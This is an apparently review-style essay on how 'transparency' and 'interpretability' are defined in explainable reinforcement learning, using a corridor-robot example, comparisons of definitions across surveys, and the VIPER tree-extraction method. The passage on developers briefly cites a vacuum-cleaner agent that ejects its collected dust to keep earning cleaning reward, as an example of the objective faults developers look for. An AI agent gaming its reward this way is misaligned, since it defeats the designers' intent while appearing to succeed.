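# Transparency and Interpretability in Explainable Machine Learning and Reinforcement Learning

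## What there is to explain in a reinforcement learning agent

Researchers in explainable machine learning try to make the behaviour of learned systems understandable to people. They often call this aim "transparency" or "interpretability", but they disagree on what either word means, partly because they have different systems in mind. Most of their methods were developed for classifiers, which take one input, such as a loan application, and return one label, such as "refuse". Reinforcement learning is a harder case because a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, such as the moves in a game or the doses in a course of treatment.

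### The parts of an agent

At every step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A designer sets the rewards so that a high total means a job well done, and leaves it to the learning process to find out how to get there. Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once more for every step of delay, so the agent tries to maximise

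r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the one after, and so on.

The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced when the agent follows its policy for a while. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and then following the policy.

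A robot is in a corridor, with its charger 2 steps to the left and a parcel 3 steps to the right. It can only move left or right. Its battery has 2 units of charge left, each step uses 1, and recharging to 10 is instant. Reaching the parcel completes the delivery and earns a reward of 10. If the robot has to take a step on an empty battery, it stops for good and the designer's reward is −20. The discount factor is 0.9.

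If the robot goes left, it reaches the charger on step 2, turns round, and delivers on step 7. If it goes right, it runs out of charge one step short of the parcel and fails on step 3. The Q-values are therefore

- left: 0.9⁶ × 10 = 5.31
- right: 0.9² × (−20) = −16.2

On the right-hand route, the robot receives the penalty on step 3, but it makes the mistake on step 1. After that step, it has 1 unit left, while the parcel is 2 steps away and the charger is 3, so it can reach neither.

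The agent can learn the detour without anyone programming it. It starts with arbitrary estimates of the Q-values and, after each step, moves the estimate for that step towards the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the best estimate in the next state. Over many trips, the 10 points for delivery affect the estimates for earlier and earlier steps. The estimate for the last step before the parcel becomes 10, the estimate for the step before that becomes 9, then 8.1, down to 5.31 for the first step left.

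### One policy in two forms

A person could write the robot's policy in one line: recharge if the battery has fewer units than the number of steps to the parcel, and otherwise go to the parcel. At the start, the robot has 2 units and the parcel is 3 steps away, so it goes left to the charger. There it has 10 units and the parcel is 5 steps away, so it turns round. The rule gives a best action from every point between the charger and the parcel, and anyone can check it in their head.

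Agents for harder tasks mostly store their policies as neural networks, and a network could control this robot too. Its inputs would be battery and distance to the parcel. Each of the 64 units in the first hidden layer would multiply the two inputs by its own weights, add the results and a constant, and apply a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A second layer of 64 units would do the same with the first layer's results, and two final outputs would give scores for "left" and "right". This size is common. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the training method PPO, used two hidden layers of 64 units to control simulated robots. Stable-Baselines3, a software library for reinforcement learning, uses the same layout by default for PPO and two other algorithms when the input is a plain list of numbers.

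The parameters, meaning all the weights and constants that training adjusts, add up as follows:

- first hidden layer: 2 × 64 + 64 = 192
- second hidden layer: 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160
- outputs: 64 × 2 + 2 = 130
- total: 4,482

If the manufacturer published all 4,482 numbers, a reader with a computer could reproduce every move the robot will make but would still have little idea why it turns left. Training does not have to put the comparison of battery with distance in any one place, and nothing in the list marks where it happens. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) describes the same problem in networks that recognise images or play Go. Researchers have every weight and operation and can inspect any internal quantity, yet they do not feel they understand how the processing works. The essay concludes that, for now, people understand such networks best through the short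 programs that define and train them.

In the corridor, an engineer could get around this by running the network on every possible input and recording the outputs, since battery levels from 0 to 10 and distances from 1 to 5 make only 55 combinations. But ten inputs with ten possible values each would make ten billion combinations.

### What a sequence of decisions adds

Someone whose loan application is refused can ask which features of the application led to the refusal, and the answer lies in the application and the model. Methods built to answer that question can also be applied to a reinforcement learning agent, because a policy network, like a classifier, turns a list of features into one output. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) grant this in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, but they criticize saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected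 the output. They argue that these maps explain an action by the current state alone and ignore the agent's goal, its plan and outside events.

The corridor example supports this. A saliency method applied to the network could show that battery and distance both mattered. An onlooker would first want to know about the charger, but the method could not reveal its role because the charger's position is not an input. The charger never moves, so the network learned its location during training and encodes it in the weights.

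States in a sequence also depend on one another. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that an action can change the next situation and every later reward. This breaks the usual assumption in machine learning that examples are independent draws from one source. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with an agent that must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. When a user asks why the agent moved right, a good answer may be that it picked up the blue key some time ago, or that it is heading for a lock it has yet to reach. These gaps in time are longer outside toy environments. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, whose effects may show only hours or months later.

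The corridor network computes its move only from the present state and its weights, so the delivery on step 7, which has not happened yet, cannot cause the robot to turn left. Deliveries matter because they shaped the weights during training. "It went left in order to deliver" is therefore either a statement about training or a forecast of where the policy leads. The statement about training can be true when the forecast is false. If someone removes the parcel without changing the network's inputs, the robot will still set off for the charger, but no delivery will follow.

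An agent may contain several learned models, which further complicates explanation. Besides the policy, it may have an estimate of future reward, a model of how the environment responds and, if it learns from demonstrations, a model of the reward itself. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that these models are intertwined, so the quality of one affects the outcome of the rest. Schulman and colleagues trained a separate value network beside the policy network in their robot experiments. For the corridor robot, a value network of the same shape with one output would add 4,417 parameters. PPO uses the value estimates to improve the policy during training, and the policy network then acts without them. So an engineer who explains a PPO robot's left turn by saying that left is worth more is citing a quantity that the policy network does not explicitly compute.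 In deep Q-learning, the network outputs Q-values and the agent picks the action with the larger one, so the same explanation describes the actual choice. In Stable-Baselines3, "policy" refers to the code that handles all the networks used in training, a usage that the library's documentation calls an abuse of language.

Finally, the policy may change over time. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that real systems, unlike laboratory ones, lack separate training and evaluation environments, so an agent may have to learn on the live system. Suppose the robot's battery ages until each step uses 2 units. The right rule is now to recharge if the battery is less than twice the distance. A robot that keeps learning will drift towards the new rule, and an explanation that was once correct will become wrong even though no one has modified the robot.

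### An action, a policy, an objective

A request to "explain the agent" can thus mean several different things. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and sorted the methods by which of five targets each one tries to explain. The questions below illustrate these targets with the corridor robot.

| Target | Question | Papers in the surveys |
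|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did it go left at the start? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which step of this trip decided how it ended? | 11 |
| Policy | How does it decide in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is it trying to maximise? | 3 |
| Learning | How did training lead to this policy? | 17 |

The figure of 3 probably understates the work on objectives, since only one of the three surveys had a category for it. But that alone doesn't explain why so much more of the work is on actions and policies.

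Researchers call an explanation of a single action local. For the robot's first move, it might cite the two Q-values, 5.31 and −16.2. Or it might give a contrast by stating that with 3 units in the battery the robot would have gone right, for a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Neither explanation shows how the robot behaves elsewhere, since a robot that always visits the charger first would make the same first move. Ruling that out requires a global explanation, which describes the whole policy, as the one-line rule does.

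Even the whole policy does not determine the objective. Suppose the designer had set the penalty for a flat battery at 0. Left would still be worth 5.31, right would be worth 0, and the robot would make the same trip. An observer who concluded that this robot recharges to avoid a penalty would be wrong, and could not discover the mistake by watching it. This is a difficulty for people who share a space with an agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) notes that agents may pursue sub-goals or switch between objectives, and that the people around them do not automatically know which aim is guiding the behaviour.

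Rachum and colleagues argue that all five targets miss patterns that recur across many episodes. Their example is a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of queries. No single play needs explaining, because the song is fine, and an account of the whole policy would make the oddity hard to find among everything else the recommender does. They propose to define a behaviour as any function that takes a policy and returns a number, where a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the corridor, one could average the probability that the policy goes left over every state in which the battery suffices to reach the parcel. The one-line rule scores 0. A network that scored 0.3 would tend to recharge needlessly, and an engineer could then ask what in training produced this tendency. Rachum and colleagues supply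 the definition and a driving simulator to try it on, and leave the explanation methods to others.

Researchers also divide explanations by how they come about. An intrinsic explanation is available when the policy itself has a form that people can read, such as a short set of rules or a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, from outside, and takes the trained policy as it finds it. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one. (Some of the 54 were after better performance, and the readability came as a by-product.)

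The same rule can be an intrinsic explanation or a surrogate. If engineers install the recharging rule in the robot, it is an intrinsic explanation and cannot misdescribe the policy, because it is the policy. If they install the network and then fit the rule to its moves, the rule is a surrogate, and it may match the network in only 53 of the 55 combinations of battery and distance. A reader could not tell from the rule's wording which kind of explanation it is.

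### Who is asking

Which of these explanations is useful depends on who wants it. According to Vouros, developers need to see the agent's inner workings. They look for faults before the agent goes into use, including faults in the objective. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. The developer of the corridor robot would want to know whether the network handles borderline cases correctly, such as a battery of 4 with the parcel 4 steps away, and whether it has found a way to earn reward that nobody intended.

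An operator, who works with the agent and answers for the outcome, has less time and different needs. According to Vouros, operators need to judge when to trust the agent and when to take control, above all when its decision is not the obvious one. Here the operator watches a robot with a parcel to deliver walk away from the parcel. If they lose patience and turn it round after one step, they will strand it with 1 unit of battery and 4 steps to go. Showing them the 4,482 parameters would not prevent this, but the message "Going to recharge first, delivery on step 7" would.

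An outside auditor reviewing the delivery later would ask which version of the policy was running that day, what rewards the designer had set, and whether the logged trajectory matches the explanation the operator received. The person waiting for the parcel may care about none of this. Gajcin and Dusparic expect non-expert users to want explanations in high-level terms and, where possible, something they can act on. The recipient would ask why the delivery took 7 steps when the robot started 3 steps away, and what would make the next one faster. One more unit of charge at the start would have made this delivery faster.

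## How researchers use the two words, and the case for treating them as one

Someone who wants to understand the corridor robot could ask for a transparent robot or an interpretable one. Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning offer little guidance on which word to use. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that some authors use "transparency" as a synonym for "interpretability" while others distinguish the two. They suggest that authors may use different words in the same sense because no official definition exists, or may have a distinction in mind that they never spell out. Readers often cannot tell which is the case.

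Puiutta and Veith want everyone to use one word, "interpretability". They define it as the ability to produce explanations of a model's decisions and present them so that non-experts understand them and can predict what the model will do. They refer readers to this discussion for a formal definition of transparency, but they never give one.

Later reviewers have not resolved the confusion. Saulières searched for papers with the keywords "explainable", "interpretable", "understandable" and "transparent". Saulières first separates methods that provide an explanation from methods that make behaviour transparent by design, and then, "by abuse of language", uses "explanations" for both. Saulières also writes that a readable surrogate makes the agent's decision-making transparent, although the opaque network still makes the decisions. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*,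 a review of 189 studies, reports no consensus on definitions. Bekkemoen treats interpretability as passive and explainability as active, in that an explainable system can justify its decisions, but then uses "explainability" for both. Bekkemoen included "transparency" among the search terms but left it out of the discussion of terminology.

These pooled searches are weak evidence that the words mean the same thing, because reviewers pool keywords to avoid missing papers. Bekkemoen's search string, for example, also contained "black box", which is not a synonym of "transparent".

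Word counts also don't settle whether transparency and interpretability mean the same thing. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) compared how often different AI research communities use words built on "explain", "interpret" and "compreh". The communities differed, but word frequency doesn't show what authors meant, and the paper didn't search for "transparent". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) counted keywords inside published definitions. "Transparency" appeared 8 times in definitions of explainable AI, and "interpretable" 3 times in definitions of explainability, so authors define some disputed words using others. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) reports that the field is converging on specific terminology. That makes papers easier to find, but authors can share a keyword and still disagree about what it means.

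### Nine sources side by side

Some papers define a word one way but measure something else. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) adopted a definition of transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. They trained an agent to play *Ms. Pac-Man* and drew saliency maps of the objects on the screen. They measured each object's influence by painting over it in the background colour and recording how much the Q-value of the chosen action changed.

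Forty people then watched five-second clips of the game and judged whether a set of maps came from the clip they had just seen. They were right 61% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since half the sets matched. The mismatched maps came from clips in which Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently, so participants could not rely on his location alone. Still, someone could match a map to a clip without knowing anything about the agent's plans. A separate task, predicting Pac-Man's next move, came closer to the definition.

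Ringer and Tokic (2026) use both words in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They convert a trained network into a decision tree, which they say improves transparency, and then cut branches because the tree is often still too complex to understand. On one version of a simulated moon landing, the tree began with 1,024 leaves (end points that each give an action) and an average reward of 236.5. Pruning it to 32 leaves lowered the average reward to 206.4. They measure interpretability by counting leaves and acknowledge that they have not tested whether people understand the smaller trees better. They also call the pruning process itself transparent, because a reader can see what each cut did.

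The table lists these five sources alongside four from outside reinforcement learning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* (2022) is a survey about networked devices. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, review explanation in AI that reasons with symbols. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, and Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, each try to distinguish between the meanings of the two words.

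| Source | Transparency | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | No definition; used for how clear a model's decisions are | Ability to produce explanations that let non-experts understand and predict the model |
| Saulières | Behaviour that people can follow by design; also claimed for agents with a readable surrogate | A policy in a form people can read, such as rules, a tree or an equation |
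| Bekkemoen | A search term without a definition | A passive property, in contrast to active explainability |
| Iyer and colleagues | Quality of an interface that lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning | No definition; the saliency maps should be "intelligible to humans" |
| Ringer and Tokic | Explicit rules; also a visible record of how the rules became simpler | Compact enough to read and simulate, measured in leaves |
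| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* | The opposite of a black box's opacity | Ability to make a model or its predictions understandable, "expressed through transparency" |
| Čyras and colleagues | A built-in characteristic that enables someone to interpret a thing | Someone's assigning a subjective meaning to a thing |
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | An account that the user understands and that matches the algorithm's logic | Any representation of the algorithm's logic, transparent or not |
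| Mohseni and colleagues | A system's providing information about how it makes decisions | Ability to support users' understanding of the model's decision process and predictions |

Researchers disagree about which word is broader. Rosenfeld and Richardson treat interpretability as broader, with transparent models as one of six ways to produce an interpretation. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, reports that Murdoch and colleagues also count transparent machine learning as part of interpretable machine learning. Mohseni and colleagues instead treat transparency as broader, with an interpretable model as one of two routes to a transparent system.

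### The case for a single goal

Despite these differences, there is a good case for Puiutta and Veith's proposal to use a single word. Nearly every definition in the table involves a person understanding something. If the operator of the corridor robot knows why it walks away from the parcel and can say what it will do next, the other word seems to add nothing.

Experiments do little to separate transparency from interpretability. Puiutta and Veith quote a definition on which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict" its results. Iyer and colleagues asked people to predict Pac-Man's moves in order to study transparency, but by that definition the same task would test interpretability equally well. To show that the two are separate goals, an experiment would need to raise one without changing the other. Ringer and Tokic come close, with a tree that is explicit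 at 1,024 leaves and compact at 32, but they measured size and reward and did not test whether people understood it.

Strict definitions have also failed to catch on. Čyras and colleagues cite two definitions of transparency, one from Rosenfeld and Richardson and one from Mohseni and colleagues, remark that the word's meaning is "even more opaque" than that of the other terms, and then write their own definition. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) stresses the difference between explaining a black box and building an interpretable model, yet it calls the field "interpretability/explainability/comprehensibility/transparency". According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, some researchers now regard the search for definitions as futile or even counterproductive, though the manifesto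 still favors defining the terms "once and for all".

This justifies pooling the two words in a literature search, but it is less convincing as a claim about goals, because people can understand different things about the same robot.

### Krishnan's doubt about the goal itself

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and its relatives lack a precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without one, nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as a small number of leaves in a decision tree, amounts to interpretability. Defining an interpretable system as one that people understand leaves the meaning unclear because, as Pedeferri (2021) explains in a summary of Krishnan's paper, the definition could refer to understanding the output, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it.

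A description of a model's inner workings may not give the reasons for its output. Krishnan compares a causal account of a neural network to the answer of a person who, when asked for their reasons, describes how their neurons are firing. For the corridor robot, the causal account of the left turn is a chain of multiplications through 4,482 parameters. The justification is that 2 units of charge will not carry the robot 3 steps, but the network may not contain anything that corresponds to this justification.

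Krishnan also argues that people mostly want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. On this view, making interpretability the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem. In the corridor example, an engineer who wants to be sure that the robot never strands itself needlessly can test all 55 situations without interpreting the network. When there are too many situations to test, a rule that someone can reason about may be the most practical way to get the same assurance. Krishnan's view allows for using interpretability as a tool in this way, and stops short of a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

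If Krishnan is right, merging the two words solves little, since the merged word would be as vague as the old ones. It would be more useful to say what someone needs to understand and for what purpose.

### Rosenfeld and Richardson's notation

Rosenfeld and Richardson try to define the words precisely with a small set of symbols. They had classifiers in mind, so the robot example needs some adjustment to fit their notation.

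- F is the set of features. For the robot these are battery and distance.
- R is the set of records, each with a value for every feature. The robot's starting situation is the record (2, 3).
- T is the target, the label that the system should learn. Nobody labels the robot's situations with the right move, so T has to stand for the moves that the trained robot makes.
- L is the algorithm that links records to targets, here the trained policy.
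- I, the interpretation, is a function that takes all of these and returns a representation of L's logic.
- E, the explanation, is the user's resulting understanding of L.

They combine the symbols in one formula:

E = I(L(R × F, T))

The formula reads from the inside out. The algorithm works on the records and targets, the interpretation represents the algorithm's logic, and the user comes to understand that logic. Rosenfeld and Richardson add that two users may reach different explanations from the same interpretation. The formula does not capture this because it has no term for the user.

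They then judge an interpretation by two standards. It is explicit if the intended user can readily understand it, and faithful if its logic resembles that of L. A transparent system must meet both standards so fully that I and L are practically identical. Something that persuades the user to accept a decision without any link to L's logic is a justification.

Here is what the standards do with four accounts of the robot:

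- The full list of 4,482 parameters is faithful, because it is the network, but it is not explicit to anyone.
- The recharging rule, fitted to the network as a surrogate, is explicit but disagrees with the network in 2 of the 55 combinations.
- The same rule, installed as the policy, is explicit and faithful, and so transparent.
- The message "Going to recharge first, delivery on step 7" is explicit to the operator but contains almost none of the policy's logic. On these definitions it is closer to a justification.

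Using one word for both ideas would hide the fact that an engineer would have to simplify the parameters but correct the surrogate. The difference would remain even if the surrogate matched the network in all 55 combinations, because the network might reach the same moves by a different calculation. Rosenfeld and Richardson blur the distinction between matching moves and matching reasons when they treat "fidelity" as an older name for faithfulness, since fidelity usually requires a surrogate to copy only the network's actions.

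Rosenfeld and Richardson's standards also conflict with Ringer and Tokic's usage. A decision tree with 1,024 leaves is explicit in the sense that every rule is written out, and Ringer and Tokic count this as a gain in transparency. Rosenfeld and Richardson use "explicit" to mean that the user understands the model, and they note that a tree can grow too large for that. Yet they also list decision trees in general as transparent, which includes trees too large to meet their definition.

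The notation also has no symbol for the reward, which is a larger gap for reinforcement learning. Rosenfeld and Richardson argue that only transparent interpretations give full information about an agent's intention, and that people need this information for the deeper kind of trust, which depends on knowing what the other party wants. They offer no experiment to support this, and the corridor example is evidence against it, since an operator could know the whole recharging rule and still not know whether the designer had penalised a flat battery.

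### A transparent system with an opaque model inside

Mohseni and colleagues reviewed 226 papers from machine learning, data visualisation and human-computer interaction, and found that researchers from different disciplines often use "transparent" and "interpretable" interchangeably. In machine learning, researchers often call a technique "interpretable" when it explains a model that people cannot interpret. Mohseni and colleagues propose using "transparent" for the whole system, including the interface where users ask questions and receive answers, and "interpretable" for the model inside it. A designer can make the system transparent by choosing a model simple enough to understand or by adding explanations to a complex one.

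This suits the operator of the corridor robot. A network with a display that reads "Going to recharge first, delivery on step 7" is a transparent system with an uninterpretable model. If engineers install the readable rule but give the operator no display or documentation, the model is interpretable but the system is not transparent. The operator may then turn the robot around and strand it, however simple the rule is. If the engineers used one word for both properties, they could call their robot understandable and overlook the missing display and documentation.

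The argument is weakest on accuracy. Mohseni and colleagues require accurate explanations in their entry for explainability, but they describe transparent AI only as a system that provides information about its decision-making. A display driven by the surrogate would provide such information even in the 2 combinations where the surrogate is wrong. The published parameters are also a doubtful case of transparency. They are information about the decision process, but Mohseni and colleagues also class transparent AI as a kind of intelligible system, which users can understand and predict.

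Applied to the same four robots, the two proposals come out as follows.

| Robot | Rosenfeld and Richardson | Mohseni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule installed, operator can read it | Transparent | Interpretable model, transparent system |
| Rule installed, operator sees nothing | Transparent to anyone who obtains the rule | Interpretable model, system not transparent |
| Network installed, display shows the fitted rule | Partly interpretable, not transparent | Uninterpretable model, transparent system |
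| Network installed, all parameters published | Not transparent | Uninterpretable model, system doubtful |

The words are interchangeable only for the first robot. The proposals disagree about the network with a display. Rosenfeld and Richardson would call it somewhat interpretable but not transparent, while Mohseni and colleagues would call the system transparent but the model not interpretable. If a warehouse ordered a "transparent" robot, a supplier who follows Mohseni and colleagues could deliver this one, and an inspector who follows Rosenfeld and Richardson would reject it.

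## Transparency as a policy that a person can read

The inspector who rejects the network with a display treats transparency as a property of the model that makes the decisions. On this view, the remedy for an opaque policy is to replace it with one that a person can read. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) set out the framework that most later authors adapt. It describes transparency and post-hoc interpretability as two routes to interpretability, which is Lipton's broad term. A transparent model lets people understand how it works. Post-hoc interpretability covers anything useful that people can learn about a trained model without necessarily seeing how it works, for example from a verbal explanation, a saliency map or a list of similar cases. Human decisions are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since nobody can follow the process in the brain.

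### Three levels

Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning and left reinforcement learning aside, but all three proposed levels of transparency apply to the corridor robot.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The recharging rule is simulatable because it takes one comparison. The network needs 2 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 4,352 multiplications for each move, which would take a person about twelve hours at ten seconds each.

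Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The rule meets this requirement too. The network's two inputs also have intuitive meanings, but its weights and hidden units do not.

Algorithmic transparency is about whether people understand the training method well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a unique solution. The rule has no automatic advantage here, because PPO has no such proof for the network, and a rule that engineers extract from that network depends on the same training. Q-learning with a separate table entry for every situation and action is proven to converge if the agent keeps trying every action and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. In the corridor, however, it would produce a table of 110 Q-values, which is harder to understand than the rule.

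Lipton warns that no type of model is transparent in itself, and that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network. In the corridor, a standard decision tree cannot compare battery with distance, because it tests one input at a time against a fixed number. It has to handle the five distances separately and needs ten leaves to express the one-line rule. A network with a single unit could subtract battery from distance and send the robot left if the result is positive. Most people would find that network easier to follow than the tree.

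Later authors kept Lipton's labels but changed their meanings. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the procedure that turns an input into an output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does the same and requires that this procedure be fully open to scrutiny. The published list of 4,482 parameters arguably meets that standard, although it fails Lipton's. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the levels, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. In Lipton's scheme, however, a short rule extracted from a PPO network can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent.

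### Rudin's case for models readable by design

Lipton is wary of giving up predictive power for transparency. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people usually don't have to. Rudin calls readable models "interpretable" and reserves "fully transparent" for those in which people understand how all the variables work together.

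Rudin first argues that simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules based on age and past crimes is about as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

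If a readable model is available, using a black box with a separate explanation has several drawbacks. The explanation will sometimes mislead unless it matches the black box everywhere, in which case it could replace the black box. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot. And users cannot easily combine a black box's output with facts the model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The corridor operator would have a similar problem if the charger broke down. They could see from the rule, but not from the parameters, that a robot with 2 units of battery is about to walk to a dead charger.

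*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's policy that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This would come close to a ban on black boxes for such decisions, because the proof would be very hard to give. Failing to find an interpretable model with similar accuracy does not show that none exists.

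Rudin's premise about accuracy is the weak point of the argument when it is applied to reinforcement learning. Rudin's main examples are predictions from tables of meaningful features. An agent that plays a game from pixels has no such features until someone builds them, and it can lose all later rewards through one wrong move.

### The same idea under other names

Surveys of reinforcement learning adopted the division between readable models and post-hoc accounts, but not the vocabulary. In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) divide methods into "transparent algorithms" and "post-hoc explainability", following *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They define a transparent model as one that is understandable on its own and give decision trees as an example, but their transparent group is much wider. It includes agents that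 learn compact representations of their surroundings, break a task into subtasks, or learn an explanation alongside the policy.

Reward decomposition belongs to this group. In the corridor, one network could estimate the reward from deliveries and another the penalty for a flat battery. At the start, the delivery estimate would be 5.31 for left and 0 for right, and the battery estimate would be 0 for left and −16.2 for right. An operator could see from these estimates that the robot goes left to avoid the penalty. But both networks would be as hard to simulate or decompose as the original, so this "transparent algorithm" would not meet Lipton's first two levels of transparency.

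In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) use "interpretability" for the readable model and "explainability" for the post-hoc operation. In the 2024 journal version, they call interpretability an "intrinsic property". They also argue that Lipton's levels reveal little about an agent as a whole and work better for its parts: the inputs, the models of the environment and reward, and the policy. For example, a corridor robot could have a readable policy but a reward function that nobody outside the company has seen.

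| Source | Readable model | Account produced after training | Word for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparency | Post-hoc interpretability | Interpretability |
| Rudin | Interpretability | Explanation, a word Rudin considers misleading here | None |
| Heuillet and colleagues | Transparent algorithm | Post-hoc explainability | Explainability |
| Glanois and colleagues | Interpretability | Explainability | Intelligibility |

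### Learning a tree from a network

A readable policy is hard to train directly. Training improves a network by many small changes to its weights, whereas a small change to a tree can alter the agent's behaviour abruptly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method that retrains a tree as the agent learns. On cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, it reached a reward of only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes. Their own method, VIPER, trains a network first and then fits a tree that imitates it:

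1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Let the network control the agent for several episodes, and record each state together with the network's action.
3. Draw a sample from the records, favouring states in which a wrong action would cost the most, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Let the new tree control the agent. Record the states it reaches, each with the action the network would have taken there, and add them to the earlier records.
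5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then keep the best tree.

Step 4 comes from an older method, DAgger. It is needed because an imperfect tree leads the agent into states that the network avoids. Suppose an early tree sends the corridor robot right when it has 2 units of battery. One step later the robot has 1 unit and is 2 steps from the parcel. The network never reaches this state, so its own trips contain no example of what to do there.

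The weighting in step 3 is VIPER's addition. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected total reward if the network acts from s onwards, and min Q(s, a) is the Q-value of the worst available action. At the start of the corridor trip, the weight is 5.31 − (−16.2) = 21.51. On its way back from the charger, the robot passes the same spot with 8 units. Going right is now worth 8.1. Going left by mistake is worth 6.56, since the robot can turn round and still deliver on step 5. The weight is therefore only 1.54. VIPER is about 14 times as likely to draw a record of the first situation as a record of the second, so the fitted tree is more likely to get the dangerous case right.

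Without the weights, the tree would match as many of the network's actions as possible, which can be the wrong goal. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a policy that differs from the best one in a single state earns no reward, while a policy that differs almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum. For networks that supply no Q-values, such as PPO's policy network, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weights then reflect how much reward a mistake would lose only as well as those probabilities do.

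In the video game Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten episodes each to produce a decision tree. The tree received a few numbers, such as the ball's position and the paddle's speed, instead of pixels. With 769 nodes, it won every point, matching the network's score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. Even smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

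### Policies written as programs

A short program can include calculations that a standard tree cannot, such as comparing battery with distance, but a good program is hard to find. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) starts from a program and searches similar programs for the one that best imitates a trained network. Like DAgger, it adds the situations the program encounters to those used for comparing it with the network. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) alternates between improving the policy with an ordinary neural training step and using imitation to find a program close to the result.

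In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) train a small network without imitation. The network is built from ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit corresponds to an if-then-else statement. The whole network translates into a program, which is short only if the network is small. The one-unit corridor network becomes "if distance minus battery is above zero, go left; otherwise go right".

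Language models can now write such programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) uses one to propose and improve control code over many rounds, and reports performance competitive with reinforcement learning. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs written with a language model outscored PPO on all six Atari games tested. PPO had only 100,000 training steps, so the result shows that the programs perform well with little experience, but not how they compare with a fully trained network.

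Whether a program is readable depends on what is in it. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives this rule for choosing which factory job to process next:

if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, then MWR

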